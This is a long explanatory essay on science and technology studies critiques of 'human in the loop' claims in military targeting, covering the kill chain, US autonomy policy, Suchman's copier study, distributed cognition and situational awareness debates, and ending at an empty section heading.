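# Science and technology studies critiques of the "human in the loop" in military targeting

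## What does "human in the loop" mean in targeting, and what is the objection to it?

In military targeting, a human in the loop is a person whose approval a system needs before it may carry out a strike. Officials use the phrase to answer the common worry that software will end up choosing whom to kill. A Pentagon official gave the standard answer in June 2026, saying the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" (NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, syndicated from Bloomberg).

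Some anthropologists and scholars of science and technology studies (STS), the social study of how people make, use and give authority to science and technology, think this answer settles much less than it seems to. They mostly accept that somebody approves the strike, but they question how much that approval means, because sensors, databases, screens and office routines have already shaped nearly everything the approver knows about the target.

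### In, on and out of the loop

In engineering, a loop describes a system that senses, acts, senses the result and acts again. With a human *in* the loop, the system stops and waits for a person's approval before acting. With a human *on* the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can halt it, as when a ship's gun fires on incoming missiles under a sailor's supervision. With the human *out* of the loop, the system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human involvement.

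US doctrine is moving along this scale, at least on paper. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its manual on joint targeting, which covers how the services decide what to fire at. It did not publish the revision, but Bloomberg's reporters read it. According to NDTV, the manual describes current practice as "in the loop" systems "in which a human initiates actions", describes future systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them, and states that the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems".

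The manual's wording obscures the difference between initiating an action and approving one. If software picks a building out of a thousand and an officer then clears it for attack, the officer is in the loop by the usual definition, but it is far from obvious that the officer initiated anything.

Some defence writers also dislike the phrase, but for a different reason. An article in War on the Rocks, a US national security outlet, argues that loop language falsely implies continuous human oversight at the tactical level, which even existing conventional weapons lack. It recommends referring instead to human judgment, exercised when someone authorises force before the weapon is launched. These writers want to shift attention to the moment of authorisation, which STS critics think already gets too much.

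### The kill chain in one strike

The kill chain is the military term for the sequence from finding a possible target to judging the result of the attack. The US version has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, and assess. To see who and what does the work at each step, suppose a force is looking for a truck that carries rockets to a launch site.

In the *find* step, a drone films a district, recognition software marks vehicles of roughly the right shape, and an analyst picks out a truck that stopped at a suspected weapons store. The *fix* step establishes where the truck is and what it is. Software links the video to map coordinates and earlier sightings, and analysts write down what they take the vehicle to be. In the *track* step, an algorithm keeps a box around the truck as it moves through traffic, and people step in when the algorithm loses the truck under a bridge or confuses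 it with a similar one.

In the *target* step, staff officers choose a weapon, check the location against a list of protected sites, run a program that estimates who else the blast would reach, and take legal advice. They then submit the plan to a commander, who approves or refuses it. In the *engage* step, a crew releases the missile and its guidance system steers it. In the *assess* step, analysts compare video from before and after the strike and record what the missile hit. Their record goes into the databases used to begin the next search.

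Officials use "human in the loop" to mean the commander at the fourth step. By then other people, using a good deal of software, have decided which truck matters, what it carries and whether it is still the same truck. The commander sees a shape on a screen that somebody has already labelled "the rocket truck". *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction* (Suchman 2016), a briefing for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, quotes the arms-control researcher Mark Gubrud on a related point, that being a target is an attribute of the weapon system or the people who command it, not of the object itself.

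Throughout the chain, a force must follow the legal principle of distinction, which allows it to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. But the law gives no positive description by which to sort people. As Suchman points out, the 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense, and the 1977 protocol essentially defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant. Whoever applies the rule therefore has to interpret the situation, for example to judge whether a driver is a fighter, a hired hand, or a farmer carrying pipes. Soldiers call this understanding of a scene situational awareness. Suchman argues that the law of war presupposes this awareness and cannot fully specify it.

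### Software that advises and weapons that select

Much of the software in the truck example consists of decision-support systems, which gather, rank or recommend while a person formally decides. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates these systems to the 1970s, when they ran on elaborate hand-built decision trees; developers now train them on data. The paper places them on the observe-orient-decide-act loop, a standard military model of decision-making from the US Air Force colonel John Boyd. They mainly help people observe and orient by turning raw intelligence into one coherent picture, and they can then generate and rank courses of action for whoever decides.

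One of the paper's examples is MetaConstellation, a product of the US data company Palantir. It combines data from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors and social media posts. Image models detect and track vehicles and structures, and language models search text for clues to an opponent's location or intent. Palantir says it can also alert users when conditions they have set are met, and answer questions in plain English. Much of this affects what a commander later believes about a possible target, such as a truck, although none of it fires a weapon.

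The most often cited definition of an autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator. However, Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, treats the lack of a shared meaning for "autonomous weapons" as a critical gap in the Pentagon's current push. The basic contrast with decision support is still clear enough. Both kinds of system could use the same recognition model, but in decision support a person decides on the target between recognition and engagement. The distinction therefore depends on what counts as deciding, which is the question STS critics take up.

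### "Appropriate levels of human judgment" and "meaningful human control"

The main US policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09. Its central rule is that designers must build these weapons so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to the use of force. The interface must be readily understandable to trained operators, give transparent feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Most autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from that review, as are certain supervised defences that intercept attacks on bases, ships and vehicles by engaging objects rather than people.

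The department's directive does not promise a human in the loop. In 2022, while an update was pending, *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, noted that the directive contained no such requirement and that the phrase never appeared in department policy. The policy section of the 2023 version also refers to judgment and does not mention the loop. Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the revision kept the 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon and does not bind the CIA, which has been actively involved in using armed drones. Yet in 2026 a defence official said the department maintains in the directive that a human operator "has always been in the loop". NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* printed the statement without comment, but the directive's text better supports CSIS's account.

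The directive's policy section sets no minimum time for a decision and no minimum amount of information about a target. The directive also applies only to weapon systems, so on a plain reading it does not cover a program that only ranks targets for an officer, however much the officer relies on the ranking.

The text may soon change. NOTUS reported that President Trump had ordered the text to be updated by early September 2026. In mid-August, *DoW Issuances*, the official list of directives from the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), still showed the version of 25 January 2023 without amendments. No replacement appears to have become public by early October.

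The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, counts three other formulas among Australia's coalition partners. Campaigners and many diplomats prefer "meaningful human control", which requires that people have enough understanding, time and power over a weapon to really control it. Suchman explains that "meaningful" is meant to rule out the idea that any form of oversight is enough. She cites a 2015 account by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre with three components: operators make informed, conscious decisions about using weapons; they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the action is lawful; and designers, testers and trainers have done what effective control requires. Horowitz later led the Pentagon's work on its 2023 directive, which nonetheless kept the phrase "appropriate levels". States are still arguing over how much of the stronger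 standard to write into international rules. UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, citing the Washington Post, reports that the draft no longer requires a human to verify AI-selected targets.

### The critics and their argument

STS scholars often use ethnography, which combines long, close observation of people at work with interviews. Armed forces seldom let outsiders observe live operations, so studies of targeting rely heavily on transcripts, investigation files, manuals and the recollections of former crew members.

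The anthropologist Lucy Suchman spent twenty years as a researcher at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center before she took a chair at Lancaster University. Her *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987) is a founding study of how people actually use machines. She also belongs to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, so she takes part in the policy dispute she studies. Jutta Weber, a German philosopher and STS scholar, has written with Suchman about human-machine autonomy and alone about the databases behind kill lists. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist known for his fieldwork among American nuclear weapons scientists, wrote *Drone* (2016) about remote warfare. The geographer Derek Gregory has traced how drone crews and the troops they support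 come to see particular people as threats.

These writers differ in emphasis, but one can put their common case as three claims.

The first is that nobody can cleanly separate human from machine agency in a targeting operation. Identifying the truck involved an analyst who chose it, software that marked it among other vehicles, engineers who trained the software, and people who labelled the training pictures. Suchman concludes that autonomy is best understood as a capacity that a particular configuration of people and technologies makes possible, not as something a human or a machine has alone. She still distinguishes between people and machines, and most of her briefing is about what soldiers can do and programs cannot, above all applying a rule in circumstances that its author could not foresee. Her claim about who or what performs a given act rests on a body of theory about how people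 and things act together.

Awareness and judgement come from the whole arrangement of people, equipment and records. The commander's sense that the truck is hostile depends on the camera's resolution, the analyst's label, the age of the entry for the weapons store and how a colleague summarised all this over the radio. If any of these were different, an equally careful commander might reach a different conclusion.

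The critics infer from this that nominal control, meaning approval by someone who lacks the time, information or authority to change the outcome, is structural. If the arrangement determines what an approver can notice and question, a poor arrangement will produce nominal approvals whoever the approver is. This shows that control *can* be nominal by design, but not how often it is. Suchman writes that different configurations make different capacities for action possible, which implies that some might support real control. Judging how often control is nominal therefore requires looking at particular cases. Wood and colleagues give a further reason to do so, which is that criticisms of one type of military AI will not always apply to another. For example, a criticism that applies to a drone crew with hours of video may not apply to an officer working down a ranked list.

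### Two simpler complaints

People often confuse this argument with complaints that machines make mistakes or that operators are lazy or biased. A US strike early in the 2026 war with Iran helps show the difference. It hit a school beside a naval base in the city of Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. According to NOTUS, the school was labelled a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data.

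People worried about errors will want better data, and several targeting experts told Bloomberg that more automation could help. For example, an automatic check against public sites such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for a person to review. Such a check might well save lives, and the STS argument is compatible with that. But a program can run correctly on a description that no longer fits the world. Drawing on David Parnas, a computer scientist who criticised American missile-defence software in the 1980s, Suchman argues that testers can verify that a program carries out its specification, but simulated tests can never definitively establish that the specification suits the actual conditions of use.

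Someone worried about operators will say that a person should have caught the mistake. Psychologists call this failing automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it, and Wood and colleagues list it among the common objections to decision-support systems. The usual remedies are training and vigilance. An STS scholar would first ask whether the approver had any other evidence. They would also ask whether the display showed how old the entry was, whether there was time to query it, and whether a query would have held up the strike. Neither NDTV nor NOTUS reports what the approver at Minab saw, so the case can't be used to choose between the two explanations. But they make different predictions. If individuals are at fault, better-trained or more sceptical approvers should refuse noticeably more bad targets. If the arrangement is at fault, replacing the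 approver should change little unless the data, the display, the time allowed or the authority to refuse also changes.

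## Why do these scholars deny that human and machine agency can be separated?

The argument goes back to a study of people using a photocopier. In the early 1980s, Xerox heard that customers found one of its large copiers too complicated. One of its responses was an "expert help system", a computer attached to the copier that would guide people through each job. Duguid (2013), in *On rereading*, sums up the idea as engineers designing the machine to understand its users because the users could not understand it.

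Suchman's *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985), the Xerox report that became her 1987 book, describes how the system instructed new users of a copier. A user first answered on-screen questions about the originals and the copies they wanted. The program used the answers to select a plan, a fixed sequence of steps for that job, and displayed the instructions. The last instruction on each display was for an action the copier could detect, such as closing a cover or pressing Start, and doing it brought up the next display. After each detectable change, the program worked backwards from the end of the job to find an unmet condition, so it could skip instructions that users had already carried out.

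This could make the copier seem attentive. When one pair of users repeated a job with their document still in place, the display skipped straight to Start, as if the copier remembered them. It did so because the cover was closed. The program had no record of their first attempt and could not detect whether there was a document on the glass.

### What the copier could register

Suchman filmed first-time users, some of them in pairs because people who have to cooperate explain to each other what they think is going on. Her transcripts had four columns: what the users said and did that the machine could not detect, the few actions it could, what the machine displayed, and the designers' reason for displaying it.

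In one episode, two people wanted four copies of a loose three-page document. The copier had a feeder that took the whole stack at once, but the pair seem to have assumed that they had to place each page on the glass separately, as on older copiers.

| What the users did and said | What the copier registered | What the display showed next |
|---|---|---|
| Put only page one in the feeder | Something in the feeder | Ready to print, press Start |
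| Searched the machine for a Start button, then found it on the screen and pressed it | Start pressed | Copies made, remove the originals |
| Asked whether it had made "four of the first", looked at the screen and said okay | Nothing | No change |
| Took out page one | Feeder empty | Remove the copies |
| Asked whether the screen said to put the next page in yet, and put in page two | Something in the feeder | Remove the originals |
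| Protested that they had moved the original and put in the second | Nothing | No change |

By the end the pair were waiting for the copier to print page two, while the program could not finish the job until the feeder was empty. One instruction was to load all their pages, but there is no sign that they read it. Anyone standing beside them who knew the copier would have caught the mistake when they asked about "four of the first", but the machine could not detect that question. Each new display seemed to the users to confirm that they were doing well. Suchman writes that the system had access to its users' behaviour only through a "key-hole", and that misunderstandings which two people would clear up in a moment became fatal to the exchange.

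Another pair had the opposite problem. They asked for five copies of a bound document, got one, and mistakenly concluded that something had gone wrong. The copier needed a loose master copy before it could make the five, and they had just made its first page. The program detected no fault, so it offered no explanation.

The design was based on a theory that people act by carrying out plans, so anyone who knows the plan can tell what each action means. Suchman disagrees, and explains why using the example of a shopping list, which she takes from the philosophers Elizabeth Anscombe and John Searle. The list gives the result the shopper wants, but not which aisles to go down or how to choose between brands, which the shopper works out in the shop. Afterwards the list can serve as a summary of the trip, but it still leaves out that work. Suchman concludes that plans neither determine the course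 of an action nor adequately reconstruct it. She argues that people respond to circumstances as these arise, using a plan as one of several aids, and calls this *situated action*.

This study supports only limited conclusions because it concerns beginners using a copier with a handful of sensors and fixed rules. A present-day system with a microphone could probably have picked up the question about "the first" and explained the feeder. Suchman acknowledges that the designers could have added a test for more than one page, but she regards such a test as a substitute for what an observer learns by listening. Better sensors give a machine more access to what its users are doing, but a copier study can't show how much more.

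The study shows an asymmetry between the user and the machine, which had very different access to the same situation. It does not show that human and machine agency are inseparable. If anything, its method depends on separating them, since the whole analysis consists of sorting the user's actions into one column and the machine's into another. The claim about inseparability came later and has other sources.

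### Configuration, apparatus and cut

Suchman argues in *Human-Machine Reconfigurations* (2007) that shared ideas about people and machines take material form, which she credits the feminist theorist Donna Haraway with calling "materialized refiguration". For example, the copier's designers pictured the user as someone who follows a plan, and they built screens and sensors for such a user. Suchman uses "configuration" to mean a joining of people and machines that embodies an idea of each.

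Suchman's essay *Agencies in Technology Design*, written shortly before that edition, brings together the hospital studies that show most clearly how a configuration affects agency. Dawn Goodwin studied anaesthesia. As a patient goes under, the work of keeping them alive passes step by step to practitioners, machines and routines, and then back to the patient. Margun Aanestad studied keyhole surgery, where the surgeon sees inside the body through a camera and monitors. What the surgeon can do depends on continual adjustment of the equipment and the room, much of it by nurses whom accounts of surgical innovation rarely mention. In both cases the capacity to act changes with the arrangement, although the people remain the same.

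These studies draw partly on actor-network theory, an approach within STS that describes the contributions of humans and nonhumans in the same terms. Suchman also draws on feminist writers, including Haraway, whose 1985 essay discusses the cyborg, a figure that is part organism and part machine. Suchman takes from it the advice to look for the labour that keeps any such combination running. Accounts that leave out this labour hide the people who do it and make the machine seem more capable than it is. In the truck example, this labour would include tagging the training images and keeping the entry for the weapons store up to date.

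The other, more radical contribution comes from Karen Barad, a physicist and philosopher. Barad builds on Niels Bohr's account of measurement in physics, in which an object and the means of observing it form a single whole. The *apparatus* is the complete arrangement, observer included, through which things become distinguishable within that whole. Each apparatus draws a boundary between observer and observed, which Barad calls an *agential cut*, and a different apparatus would draw it elsewhere. On this view, the relation comes before the things it relates, and agency is enacted in the relation rather than owned by any party to it.

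Charles Goodwin watched archaeologists record the colour of soil by wetting a trowelful and holding it behind holes in a standard colour chart. The soil never quite matches the chart, so an archaeologist has to judge which colour is nearest. The recorded colour is a fact about the soil, but it exists in this form only because of the chart, the water and a trained observer.

Cuts can also move while the equipment stays the same. Susanne Bødker, who studied computer-based work, observed that people usually work *through* an interface on something else, but work *on* the interface itself when it is unfamiliar or faulty. For a drone operator examining a truck, the video is part of the looking, but if it freezes, the operator starts examining the video instead.

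These claims differ a good deal in strength. Nobody disputes that keyhole surgeons need cameras. A stronger claim is that the capacity to see inside the patient belongs jointly to the surgeon, the camera and the nurses. Barad makes a still stronger claim, that surgeon and camera become distinct things only through some such arrangement. The hospital studies don't establish this, because a reader could accept every observation in them and still think that surgeon and camera are distinct things before the surgeon uses the camera.

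### From the clinic to weapons

Suchman and Weber applied this way of thinking to military systems in *Human–machine autonomies* (2016), a chapter in a collection on autonomous weapons. They open with a quotation from Barad about practices that we help to shape and that shape us in turn. A second quotation, from a Pentagon planning document, describes research as "advancing" from automatic systems that need human control towards autonomous ones that don't. Suchman and Weber reject the idea that this advance is inevitable. They see growing automation as the effect of particular practices, which people could change.

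These scholars say they aim to strengthen the case against automating weapons by looking beyond the individual soldier or robot. Anyone who asks which of the two would decide better is already assuming that each decides alone. They trace that assumption through the history of artificial intelligence, including early cybernetics (the mid-century science of feedback and control in animals and machines) and behaviour-based robotics, which builds robots that react directly to their surroundings. *Crossing the line*, a post on Derek Gregory's blog Geographical Imaginations, reproduces a longer draft of their summary, in which they credit both fields with challenging the premises of individual agency, so part of the critique of autonomy comes from engineering.

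Suchman and Weber deny that agency sits in separate individuals, but they keep the lesson from the copier and still insist on saying how people and machines differ. In debates about weapons, they write, "the articulation of differences between humans and machines is key".

Later critics in this line have examined a simulation made for the Future Combat Air System, a European project to connect fighter jets, drones and software. In one scenario, the operator sees an aerial view of two vehicles. The software labels one a Russian air-defence vehicle, with a probability of 83 per cent, and outlines what it classifies as a gun and a radar. The operator can click for more background before confirming. The designers want to help a person who remains accountable make balanced and conscious decisions.

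The critics reply that this treats the operator's judgement as already complete and needing only better tools. On a crowded street, the software would have to preselect vehicles, and someone would have to set the probability above which it highlights one. A high threshold would hide some real targets from the operator, while a low one would highlight more vehicles that aren't targets. Checking the background of every vehicle would sacrifice much of the speed that justified the software. Another person's choice of threshold therefore helps determine which vehicles the operator judges.

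### Does inseparability follow?

The simulation is good evidence of dependence, but it does not show that human and machine contributions are inseparable. One can still identify the threshold, who set it, what the software calculated and who clicked. The critics themselves rely on these distinctions when they object that attention goes to the click rather than the threshold.

A capacity can depend on a relation between two things that are easy to tell apart. An officer can give orders only because subordinates will obey them, but the officer and the subordinates are still different people. So even if a capacity exists only in the configuration of human and machine, it does not follow that we cannot tell whose agency is whose. Suchman's argument would fail if it rested on that inference.

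In *Agencies in Technology Design*, Suchman adopts Barad's demand for an account of how humans and nonhumans are related that also covers their asymmetries and differences. On this view, the boundaries between people and machines are real, but people draw them rather than find them in nature. They draw them in particular places and for particular purposes, and other people live with the results. Barad adds that we need boundaries in order to mean anything, and that for the same reason they are never innocent.

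On this reading, these scholars claim that drawing a line between human and machine is itself a practice with consequences. Under the Pentagon's directive on autonomy, for example, a program that ranks targets can apparently escape the senior review that an autonomous missile must pass, because the program falls outside the directive's scope. Nothing about the software's influence on who dies requires that boundary. A loop diagram with a single box marked "human" at the moment of approval draws a similar line. The diagram isn't false, but it puts the analyst, the engineer and the person who set the threshold on the machine's side, so anyone looking for human control will look only at the approver.

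This reply seems right, and it is weaker than the slogan that agency cannot be separated. On this view, we can separate human from machine agency in several ways, none of them neutral, and whoever picks one should be ready to defend it. Accepting this doesn't require Barad's metaphysics. Someone who believes that officers and computers exist independently of each other can still agree that the choice of boundary determines who gets reviewed, trained or blamed.

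If no boundary is neutral, however, neither is the critics' own, and there is no obvious point at which to stop widening the frame. According to its subtitle, Suchman's chapter "Il/legal War", in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), expands meaningful human control "from Military Operations to Democratic Governance". Perhaps voters and legislators do belong in the frame, but the more people it includes, the less any one of them could have done about a given strike. A sensible way to decide what to include is to ask what would have happened if a given person, database or threshold had been different. The answer doesn't settle who is responsible, but it keeps things from being included merely because they are connected.

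### Irreplaceable judgement and shared capacity

Suchman's briefing paper for the 2016 UN weapons talks makes two claims that seem to conflict. She says that autonomy depends on the configuration, and a few pages later, in an appendix answering a diplomat's questions, she calls human judgement "key, and irreplaceable" in identifying lawful human targets. A defence ministry could fairly ask why the human part of the configuration should be protected if the capacity belongs to the configuration, since another one, with better sensors and no officer, might do as well.

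In *The age of machine autonomy*, Bächle (2023) argues that comparing human and machine autonomy is fruitless, because people start from such different premises that their answers are predictable. Machines are not autonomous in the human sense, but it is questionable whether humans are either, and both rely heavily on things outside themselves. If dependence is all that matters, humans and machines are in the same position, and calling humans "irreplaceable" looks like a prejudice.

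Suchman's answer has to come from the asymmetry she found at the copier, which is that people and machines both depend on their circumstances, but in different ways. In the briefing she argues that a machine can direct itself only if its designers specify unambiguously the conditions under which it should act, whereas a soldier can work with a rule that leaves those conditions open. She also warns against phrases like "sense, think and act", which people use for both a robot bolted to an assembly line and a soldier in a village, although only the robot works in surroundings that engineers have arranged to suit it.

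This removes the outright contradiction. Human judgement can be irreplaceable, in that no other part of the configuration can do its job, and still be unable to do that job alone. A keyhole surgeon can't operate without the camera, but the camera can't decide what to cut. The briefing's definitions fit this reading, since they are cuts drawn openly and for a stated purpose. Suchman tells the diplomats that human control marks a discontinuity, so a weapon either has autonomy or doesn't. She accepts that autonomy can be defined objectively, provided "objectively" means by criteria that people have agreed on and can be held to. She also sets aside defensive systems that respond to unambiguous signals from an incoming device.

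Judgement depends on how people and machines are configured, so a bad configuration can leave an officer unable to make a judgement that no other part of the system can make. Suchman writes that she worries less that autonomous weapons might get round human control than that they could make it impossible, since increasing automation shortens the time available for assessing a situation. She thinks "human-machine teaming", the usual proposal for combining the strengths of both, works only where the design preserves that time.

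Describing her work with Weber in *Intervening in the 'rise' of the lethal autonomous weapon*, Suchman argues that there is an urgent need to "reinstate human deliberation" in matters of life and death precisely because human capacities are increasingly inseparable from technologies. This argument leaves out a step, since inseparability by itself would be just as good a reason to stop worrying about the human component. The conclusion follows only with the added premises that deliberation is the human contribution and that technical arrangements can displace it.

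Much of the briefing's argument depends on this asymmetry, which is harder to defend now than it was in 2016. Suchman presents it as an empirical finding and puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that machines can identify lawful human targets, though she adds that she thinks the problem is unsolvable. She anticipates the objection from machine learning and answers that learning programs still depend on data in specified formats. That answer is less convincing now, because developers no longer write out condition by condition what today's large models should do, and these models often cope with vague instructions about situations that nobody listed in advance. This doesn't show that they can tell a fighter from a farmer carrying pipes, and the burden of proof can reasonably stay where she put it. But the premise that machines need unambiguous rules is no longer safe, and a defender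 of her position would do better to argue from how particular systems perform in combat conditions.

When the briefing contrasts human with machine autonomy, it also describes the human kind as "legally accountable". A soldier who attacks the wrong person can be asked to explain, disciplined or put on trial, but a recognition model can't. This difference comes from law and institutions, not from what either of them can perceive, so it would remain even if the model sorted people as well as the soldier did.

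## Is situational awareness in an operator's head or in the arrangement around them?

Most research on situational awareness treats it as a state of one person's mind. The standard account comes from Mica Endsley, an American engineer who later served as Chief Scientist of the US Air Force. In 1995 she defined situational awareness as perceiving the elements of an environment, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what they will do in the near future.

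Each of these levels depends on the one below. An officer considering the rocket truck first has to notice the vehicle, its speed and the people near it. Comprehension means recognizing it as a rocket truck on its way to a launch site. Projection means expecting it to arrive in ten minutes, after passing a crowded market. The officer could miss the truck, misread it, or fail to foresee that it will pass the market. Endsley separates situational awareness from the decision, because a fully aware officer can still choose badly. In *Situation Awareness*, Wickens (2015) strongly endorses the concept as useful and also stresses this separation.

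In Endsley's best-known test of situational awareness, researchers stop a simulator exercise without warning, blank the screens and ask the operator where a truck is, what it is carrying and where it will be in five minutes. They score the answers against the simulator's record. A simpler method is to ask operators to rate their own awareness afterwards, but people who missed something important don't know to give themselves a lower rating.

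The freeze test can expose gaps that operators never noticed, and it lets designers compare two displays fairly. But scoring it requires a record of the correct answers. A simulator has one because a programmer decided before the exercise that the truck was hostile. Nobody has such a record in a war, where investigators may need months to work out who was in the vehicle. The test therefore measures how well an operator grasps a situation that somebody has already described.

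### Boyd's loop

Military writers usually connect awareness to action through John Boyd's observe-orient-decide-act loop. Most show it as a circle of four steps in which the faster side gains the advantage. Boyd had been a fighter pilot and instructor, and the idea suits a dogfight, where a pilot who reacts sooner leaves the opponent responding to a position that has already changed.

Suchman's *Imaginaries of omniscience* (2022), a critique of Pentagon plans to automate intelligence, cites Chet Richards's point that Boyd never drew the observe-orient-decide-act (OODA) loop as a simple circle. Boyd's own 1996 diagram puts most of the detail into orientation, which includes cultural traditions, previous experience and new information. Orientation feeds back into observation, so what people look for depends on what they already believe. According to Richards, most actions should flow directly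 from orientation, without an explicit decision.

This makes Boyd an awkward authority for anyone who relies on the approval step, because if he was right, much of the outcome is settled before the commander formally decides. Boyd also wanted a whole force to share one orientation, so that subordinates could act on their superiors' intent without detailed orders. That saves time, but people with the same outlook may also make the same mistake, so their agreement is poor evidence that they are right.

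In 1997 Endsley and a colleague presented her model to the Air Force as a fuller account of observing and orienting. They described decision-makers as matching the current situation to a stock of familiar types, each with a known course of action. The match need not be exact and can be almost instantaneous. Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, gave a version of this view in January 2021 as co-chair of a US commission on AI. He said the aim was to ensure that "the commander's perceived reality equals actual reality". He expected AI tools to be right more often than people facing a "tsunami of data".

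### One position fix on a Navy ship

The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied awareness differently, treating a team and its instruments as a single thinking system. For *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), he observed navigation on the bridge of a US Navy helicopter carrier he calls the *Palau*. Near land, the team fixed the ship's position every few minutes from the directions of landmarks.

The plotter, who works at the chart table, begins a fix by picking three landmarks, such as a lighthouse, a water tower and the end of a pier. The recorder passes their names by telephone to two sailors, one on each side of the ship, who find them through sights mounted on compass dials. When the recorder says "mark", the sailors read off the directions, or bearings. The recorder writes them in a log and repeats them aloud. For each bearing, the plotter draws a line on the chart back from the landmark towards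 the ship. The ship should be where the lines cross.

Two lines that aren't parallel will cross somewhere even if one is badly wrong, so the third line serves as a check. Because real bearings are imperfect, the three lines usually form a small triangle instead of meeting at one point. If a sailor has sighted the wrong tower, the triangle will probably be large, and the plotter can ask for the bearing again.

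The plotter then projects the ship's course to the next fix. A nautical mile is about 2,000 yards, so a ship covers roughly 100 yards in three minutes for every knot of speed. At ten knots it will be about 1,000 yards further on. The plotter marks that point and uses it to choose the next landmarks.

| Person | What they have | What they depend on others for |
|---|---|---|
| Sailor at a sight | A landmark in view and its direction | The ship's position on the chart |
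| Recorder | All the bearings and the time | Whether each sight was on the right landmark |
| Plotter | The lines, the position and the projected course | The bearings, and the identity of what the sailors sighted |
| Officer directing the ship | The position and advice on the next turn | The measurements and the plotting behind the advice |

Hutchins concludes that the team has cognitive abilities that none of its members has alone. Once the lines are on the chart, the plotter knows where the ship is, but doesn't know everything that makes the position trustworthy, because part of that depends on what a sailor saw through a sight on the other side of a wall. A commander who sees a vehicle labelled "the rocket truck" likewise has a conclusion without most of the evidence for it. The plotter can at least see a sign of trouble in the triangle, while a label on a screen may come with no similar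 sign.

On one entry into harbour, the ship's gyrocompass failed. The sailors could measure directions only relative to the bow, and had to add the ship's magnetic heading and two corrections to every reading. After dozens of bearings, they had settled into a way of dividing the arithmetic that nobody had planned. Hutchins uses the episode to show that a group can find a way of working before any member can describe it. The episode also fits Suchman's point that people and equipment contribute differently, since the sailors, not the equipment, reorganised the work.

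Navigation is an easy case for this kind of analysis because the coast doesn't move, surveyors have charted it, and everyone on the bridge agrees on what a correct answer would be. But people in a targeting cell may see the same truck on their screens and still disagree about what would make its driver a lawful target.

### Distributed awareness and Endsley's reply

The ergonomist Neville Stanton and his colleagues developed this approach into a theory of distributed situational awareness. *Is situation awareness all in the mind?* identifies three places where researchers have located awareness. Psychologists put it in individual minds, so that a team's awareness is the sum of its members'. Engineers put it in the displays and other objects that people use. Systems ergonomists, including Stanton's group, look for it in the interaction between people and those objects.

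*Distributed Situation Awareness* (Salmon, 2008), a doctoral thesis from this group, applied the theory to teamwork. The group searches recordings and interviews for the concepts people were using, links these into a network, and marks who had access to each one and when. On this view, team members can have different pictures of the situation, as the plotter and the sailors do, provided these are compatible and the members pass each other the right information.

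For the truck, such a network might show that the database held the date of the weapons store's last inspection, but that nobody passed it to the commander. A freeze test would show only that the commander didn't know the date. The network gives designers more information, but the analyst still has to choose which concepts belong in it, which is easier after the strike than before.

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, objects more fundamentally to the concept. He and a colleague argue that Endsley's model treats awareness as a mirror of an outside world, an idea they trace to the seventeenth-century separation of mind from matter. Dekker also objects, on more practical grounds, to using the concept to assign blame. After an accident, investigators know which detail mattered, so they can nearly always say the operator "lost situational awareness". The phrase describes the gap between what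 the operator knew then and what the investigators know now, but does not explain it.

The phrase has practical consequences. *Situation Awareness and Team Performance* cites a review that named lack of situational awareness as the leading cause among more than 200 aviation mishaps. Dekker and his colleague also point to an operator who went to prison after prosecutors argued that he had neglected a duty to maintain situational awareness, though they concede that he might have gone to prison anyway on another charge.

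*Broken components versus broken systems* (2015), from Stanton's side of the debate, partly agrees with Dekker. It says he would be right if awareness belonged only to individuals, but argues that systems lose it. Endsley accepts neither position. In *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015), she argues that her critics have misread her model. She says it includes feedback, because people act on their surroundings and then look again. She also says that displays and written notes can supply awareness but, being objects, have none themselves.

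Endsley's stronger objection to the distributed theory is that if awareness belongs to the whole system, it would seem to be enough for the necessary information to be somewhere in it, even if the person deciding never receives it. Supporters of the theory reply that this misunderstands them, because what a system can do depends on how its parts interact as well as on what each contains.

Both sides have something to explain in a 2009 airstrike near Kunduz, Afghanistan, which Suchman recounts from Christiane Wilke's study of the transcripts and documents. Taliban fighters had stolen two NATO fuel trucks, which got stuck on a sandbank and drew a large crowd. The German commander, Colonel Georg Klein, at first followed the scene through grainy video from a bomber overhead. When the bomber left to refuel, he obtained more aircraft by declaring that troops were in contact with the enemy and faced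 an imminent threat, although no troops were there. The pilots who arrived repeatedly questioned the order, but the German air controller told them that intelligence showed everyone below to be hostile. The strike killed more than 100 people, most of them arguably civilians.

The pilots voiced their doubts over the radio, so those doubts were present in the system. Endsley is right that this did not make the person who decided adequately aware. But even a thorough test of Klein's perception and comprehension would not explain why the pilots' questions had so little effect. Explaining that requires looking at who outranked whom, and at a procedure that released aircraft once an officer used a particular category. None of this excuses Klein for making the declaration without clear evidence.

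The dispute is partly about definition and partly philosophical. *State-of-Science* notes that situational awareness has no universally accepted definition and is an unusually contentious topic. Flach (2015), in *Situation Awareness*, describes the choice as one between treating mind and matter as two systems or as one. In practice, the choice affects what investigators look for when they judge an approval. Endsley's model directs them to what the approver understood, while the distributed theory directs them to whether a doubt raised elsewhere could have reached the approver and changed the decision. A serious investigation needs to examine both, and neither theory rules that out.

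### How a situation becomes information

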